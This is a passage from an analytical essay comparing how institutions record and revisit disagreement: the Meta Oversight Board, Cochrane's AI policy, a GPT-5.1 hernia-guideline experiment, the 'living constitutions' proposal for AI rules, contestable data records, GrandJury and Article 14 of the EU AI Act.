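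In the Board's best-known case, Facebook acted on the Board's decision but not on a minority's proposal. In May 2021, the Board upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump but objected that it had no end date, and gave the company six months to choose a penalty consistent with its rules. Facebook responded with a two-year suspension and new penalties for public figures during civil unrest. A minority of the Board had also wanted suspended users to recognise their wrongdoing before they could return, but Facebook instead tied Trump's return to whether the risk to public safety had receded.

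Meta's responses to the Board's recommendations are a poor guide to the Board's influence. The company sorts its responses into categories that include full implementation, partial implementation and work it says it already does. Any success rate depends on whether the last category counts as a success, and none of the categories shows whether a minority's argument made a difference.

Meta also keeps control of its rules. In January 2025, it loosened its policy on hateful conduct and announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States. In April, the Board criticised Meta for making the changes hastily and publishing no assessment of their effects on human rights. The Board could recommend that Meta assess those effects but could not reverse the changes.

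### Responsibility for evidence reviews

In a systematic review, researchers collect all the studies on a question and judge how strong the evidence is. They have to decide which studies qualify, how biased each one might be and how certain the overall conclusion is, and AI tools can now suggest answers to all of these. Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which all publish such reviews, set out a joint policy in November 2025.

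*Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy under which review authors remain accountable for the whole review, including the decision to use AI. They must report any AI that makes or suggests a judgement. They should name the tool, its version and the dates of use, explain why it suits the review, and describe its limitations and any interests they have in it. Where practical, they should also publish the tool's inputs and outputs.

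A reader of such a report would know that the authors used a model to help judge the studies, but not necessarily where they overruled it. Flemyng and colleagues suggest using AI as a second reviewer when a rapid review has only one person to screen abstracts, since a single screener wrongly excludes an estimated 13% of relevant studies. A second reviewer is useful because its decisions sometimes differ from the first reviewer's, but the policy doesn't require authors to report how often this happened or how they settled the differences. Readers might be able to reconstruct the disagreements from the model's published outputs, but only if the authors also publish their own decision on each study.

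### A model that advised where experts had stayed neutral

A comparison of surgical guidelines shows why such disagreements are worth recording. A parastomal hernia is a bulge beside a stoma, a surgical opening in the abdomen that lets out waste. In 2017, an expert panel of the European Hernia Society issued guidelines on nine questions about preventing and treating these hernias. In *Lessons Learned From AI-Assisted Guideline Generation in Parastomal Hernia Repair*, Śmietański, Zamkowski and Tyszka (2026) gave GPT-5.1 the 52 clinical papers behind those guidelines and asked it to write its own recommendations using GRADE, a method that rates the certainty of evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation.

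On several questions with weak evidence, the panel had declined to recommend anything and the model went further.

| Question | Expert panel | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Should patients with few or no symptoms wait instead of having surgery? | No recommendation | Weak recommendation to wait |
| Keyhole or open surgery? | No recommendation | Weak recommendation to consider keyhole surgery for suitable patients in experienced centres |
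| Which technique for open surgery? | No recommendation on where to place the mesh, or for or against a biologic mesh laid on top | Synthetic mesh behind or beneath the muscle where feasible; strong recommendation against laying cross-linked collagen mesh on top |
| Which mesh material? | No specific recommendation | Synthetic mesh; routine use of biologic mesh discouraged |

The model's argument for waiting was that hernias often return after repair, while many that show up on scans never cause symptoms. The panel had the same studies and didn't consider them good enough to support advice. Both positions are defensible because they depend on how much uncertainty a doctor should accept before giving advice, which Śmietański and colleagues rightly treat as a value judgement and leave to people.

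The model's advice was not always cautious, however. Its strong recommendation against collagen mesh relied on one long-term series of patients, in which recurrence was very high.

The study also overstates the overall agreement. Śmietański and colleagues report full or nearly full agreement on six of the nine questions, but their own table lists full agreement on four, a mixed result on one and partial agreement on four. They defined partial agreement as advice in the same general direction, but in the table above, the panel mostly gave no direction that the model could match.

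The researchers had also shown the model the 2017 guidelines and told it not to copy them, so the matches are weak evidence that it could have produced the same advice independently. They ran the test once, and the study doesn't show whose advice would be better for patients. The useful result is the list of questions on which the model and the guidelines differed. A panel that updates the guidelines could discuss each question and publish its reasons for staying neutral, along with whether its members were unanimous and what evidence would change their minds. At present, "no recommendation" could mean that everyone found the evidence too thin or that the panel was split.

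### A proposal to write minority views into a model's rules

The procedures so far deal with cases, studies or recommendations. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, propose recording dissent in the rules that shape an AI model's behaviour. In a method called Constitutional AI, developers write down principles in a document known as a constitution and train a model to follow it. Beltoft and colleagues have in mind national models, such as one for Denmark, whose constitutions citizens would help to write and revise. A committee would decide on each provision and give it one of three statuses:

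| Status | When it applies | What the constitution contains |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | Discussion leads to a text without serious objections | One text |
| Contested | Good-faith disagreement remains after discussion | A primary text and one or more minority texts, with who proposed each and why |
| Underdetermined | The authors deliberately leave the matter open, for instance because different countries' laws conflict | Only what can be fixed in advance |

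Any participant could ask the committee to mark a provision as contested, but would have to show that the disagreement persists after informed discussion, belongs to a group in society and not only to individuals, and concerns values rather than facts that evidence could settle.

Suppose a school chatbot's constitution requires it to tell parents when a 15-year-old asks about contraception. The provision passes all three tests if parents' groups support it, youth organisations oppose it because they value teenagers' privacy, and discussion doesn't change their minds. If the groups disagree only about whether the rule would stop teenagers from asking for help, the committee should look for evidence instead.

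The tests should stop people from using "contested" to avoid hard decisions, but a single person with a good argument and no group behind them would fail the second test. The proposal also treats commitments based on human rights as settled from the start, even though people who accept the same rights often disagree about what those rights require.

Beltoft and colleagues want the committee that writes the primary text to write the minority texts too. They fear that a different body would write systematically worse minority texts, and that the minority would lose because of the poor drafting. But this arrangement lets the majority choose how the minority's case is worded. Black wrote his own dissent, so he could choose the narrower argument that later prevailed. As a compromise, the committee could help draft the minority texts and the minority could approve the final wording.

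The committee would review contested provisions on a fixed schedule. It could mark one as settled if the disagreement had faded, or make a minority text the primary one. The record would also show whether the same group kept losing, which might mean that others had taken control of the process.

It is less clear what a contested provision would change in practice. A model could describe both positions, follow the primary text by default while allowing some deployments to use the minority text, or pass the case to a person. Beltoft and colleagues leave this choice to the people who train and deploy the model. They give minority texts equal standing in the document, but that standing could have no practical effect if a developer always trained on the primary text.

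### What the simulation can show

Beltoft and colleagues simulated 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50 to test whether bad actors could take over the process. Developers held half the committee's seats, and randomly chosen citizens held the other half. The researchers assumed that every developer was honest and that some citizens tried to get harmful provisions adopted. They counted a run as a success if at most 10% of the provisions in the final constitution were harmful. At least 95% of runs succeeded when no more than 55% of citizens were bad actors.

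This result follows largely from the assumptions. In the simulation, an honest member votes for a harmful provision by mistake 15% of the time, and a bad one votes for it 95% of the time. If b is the share of bad actors among citizens, they hold 25b seats on average, so:

expected votes for a harmful provision = 0.15 × (50 − 25b) + 0.95 × 25b = 7.5 + 20b

A provision needs 25 votes. If half the citizens are bad actors, a harmful provision gets about 17.5 votes on average and is usually rejected. The expected vote reaches 25 only when b is about 0.88. Runs start to fail well before that because some committees by chance have more bad members than average, and the members never change during a run. If developers were no more honest than citizens, the expected vote would become 7.5 + 40b, and harmful provisions would usually pass once b exceeded about 0.44. The honest developers therefore provide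 much of the protection, and giving them three quarters of the seats removed the danger almost entirely. Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that this would also leave citizens with less power.

In another attack, citizens flooded the committee with false claims that provisions were contested. The process kept out harmful text until more than 80% of citizens took part, but it handled genuine claims poorly. Across all runs with this attack, the committee granted only 46% of them on average, mostly because it couldn't get to the rest. The committee was overloaded even without an attack, because the simulation generates 20 new proposals per round and lets it handle 20 items, so every claim of disagreement adds to the backlog. With no bad actors, 465 items were still waiting at the end.

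The simulation can therefore show how votes and workloads add up under stated assumptions. It can't test the main idea of the proposal, because it uses hidden labels to settle whether each provision is harmful and whether the dissent is genuine, and in reality people would disagree about both. It also contains no texts, so it can't show whether minority texts would be fair or whether losing groups would accept the outcome.

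### Contestable records with a named owner for each threshold

*Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (Akhtar and Freeman, 2026) proposes detailed records for labelling industrial data. AI agents suggest a label and argue for or against it, citing sources. A human steward can accept, reject, change or add arguments before anything takes effect.

In their invented example, the system has to decide why a ventilation unit failed. The candidates are a faulty sensor and a loose damper linkage. Each argument starts with a score between 0 and 1, which the system adjusts for the arguments that support or attack it:

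strength = σ(starting score + 0.3 × (strength of supporters − strength of attackers))

Here σ is the logistic function, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. The system repeats the calculation ten times, then subtracts the strength of the arguments against each candidate from the strength of those in favour. The sensor leads by 0.907 to 0.839. The steward then rejects one argument because it cites a bulletin about sensor faults that doesn't cover this unit's serial number, and adds a technician's note that replacing the sensor hadn't fixed the problem. The sensor's score drops to −1.016 and the linkage wins.

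The record includes the rejected argument, the reason for rejecting it, the evidence, the steward's identity, and the scores before and after. A later engineer can see that someone considered the bulletin and why they dismissed it. The scores are less reliable, because Akhtar and Freeman chose the starting values for illustration, and because two of the arguments for a faulty sensor came from the same repair claim, so the system partly counted the same evidence twice.

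The most useful part of the proposal for disputed cases is how it handles escalation. A quick first model would send only low-confidence labels to the full argument process, and a steward would still review the others. Akhtar and Freeman treat the confidence threshold for escalation as a decision that needs a named owner and must appear in every record it affects. If the owner later raised the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90, a search could find the decisions with confidence between those values that had skipped the full process. Studies of escalation usually report a threshold without saying who would be responsible for it in use.

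The proposal would also allow only verified decisions to serve as precedents, and withdrawing a precedent would flag every decision that had relied on it.

Much of this design hasn't been built yet. A prototype runs the argument process for a single sensor on synthetic data, but it lacks the threshold and the control on precedents. It also overwrites an argument when someone edits it a second time, which would lose part of the history. Akhtar and Freeman have not measured whether the process improves decisions or how much work it adds. Akhtar works for the company whose database the prototype uses. Their examples have factual answers, so the design hasn't been tested on disputes about values.

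### Votes that fade over time

In Cho (2025), in *GrandJury*, the aim is to keep evaluations of AI output up to date when there is no correct answer. People vote on an output under a published set of criteria, and newer votes gradually replace older ones:

new score = α × old score + (1 − α) × average of the new votes, where α = e^(−λ × time elapsed)

With λ at 0.1 per day, α is 0.74 after three days. If the old score was 0.72 and three new votes average 0.77, the new score is 0.73.

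The formula lets a score follow changing opinion, but the weight of new votes depends only on elapsed time, not on how many people voted. At the same λ, a single new vote after 30 days without votes would determine 95% of the score.

GrandJury also flags an output as ambiguous when the votes vary too much. Cho gives two limits for the variance, 0.5 and 0.05. Only 0.05 can work, because the variance of votes between 0 and 1 never exceeds 0.25. Votes of 1, 0 and 0 have a variance of 0.22 (not 0.11, as Cho states), so GrandJury would flag the output under the 0.05 limit.

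The system logs each vote with its time, a pseudonym for the voter and the criteria used. The log has no field for reasons, so a curator who looks into a flagged output can see that people disagreed but not why. Letting older votes fade makes sense for jokes that go stale, but a minority that spots a lasting safety problem would lose influence as newer votes arrived. Cho demonstrates the system on 149 jokes from 31 models but reports no human votes on them, so there is no evidence yet of how the scores behave.

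### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Cho presents GrandJury as consistent with the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include many systems used in hiring, credit, education and policing, but not ordinary content moderation.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, ignore or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

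These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

Article 14 gives a person the power to disagree with a system, but it has no procedure for people who disagree with one another. Its closest provision covers remote biometric identification, for example when a camera system matches a face to a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Either person can therefore veto action by not confirming the match, which is a sensible precaution when a mistake could lead to an arrest.

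Even then, the Act doesn't require the dissenter to give reasons. Article 12 requires the logs of these biometric systems to identify the people who verified a result. An organisation could comply with Articles 12 and 14 and still have no record of why its reviewers disagreed, or of how often they overruled the system. Article 14 also doesn't require anyone to change a rule or threshold that keeps causing the same dispute.

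### Four questions for each arrangement

| | Who decides? | Who may appeal? | What do they store? | What triggers revision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Supreme Court (in use) | A majority of the judges | Nobody can appeal further, but a new litigant can raise the same question | The ruling and signed dissents with reasons | A new case that the Court agrees to hear |
| Oversight Board (in use) | A majority of the Board on the post; Meta on the rules | Users, after Meta's own appeals; Meta can refer cases | The ruling and unsigned minority views with reasons | A recommendation that Meta accepts, or a later case |
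| Cochrane and partners' AI policy (in use) | The review's authors | The policy sets out no appeal | Which AI tools made or suggested judgements, and why they were suitable | Better evidence about AI tools, for the policy itself |
| Hernia guidelines (in use; the AI version was an experiment) | An expert panel | The comparison describes no appeal | Recommendations and the certainty of the evidence | The next update, typically after three to five years for clinical guidelines |
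| Living constitutions (proposal) | A committee of developers and citizens | Any participant can ask for contested status | Primary and minority texts, with their supporters and reasons | A scheduled review or a new proposal |
| Contestable data records (partial prototype) | A steward on each label; a named owner on the threshold | A reviewer can send any label to the full process | Evidence, all arguments, edits and the threshold | A withdrawn precedent or changed source |
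| GrandJury (software without reported votes) | Voters, through an average | Nobody, though a curator can call another vote | Votes, times, pseudonyms and criteria, without reasons | New votes or an ambiguity flag |
| Article 14 (law that does not yet apply) | The people assigned to oversee the system | Article 14 provides no appeal | Nothing about disagreement | Nothing in Article 14 |

The arrangements differ most in the last column. A stored dissent has no effect until somebody with authority looks at it again. In the Supreme Court, that happened after 21 years, when a prisoner wrote his own petition. Meta can decline a recommendation. The living constitution's scheduled review doesn't depend on a new complaint, and the data-governance proposal includes a way to identify which past decisions a change affects. Both would improve on waiting for the right case, but they would create more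 work for the people who decide, and the simulated committee couldn't keep up even when everyone was honest.

The column on appeals shows that none of these three schemes lets the person affected by a decision challenge it. The data steward, the voters and the people overseeing a high-risk system are all on the deciding side, though a separate article of the EU Act allows complaints to regulators. A person who brings a challenge may know something the decision-makers don't, as the shopkeeper who wrote about spoiled food did in the study of public comments. An institution that gives such people no way to object can miss the most important objection, even if it records all its internal disagreements perfectly.
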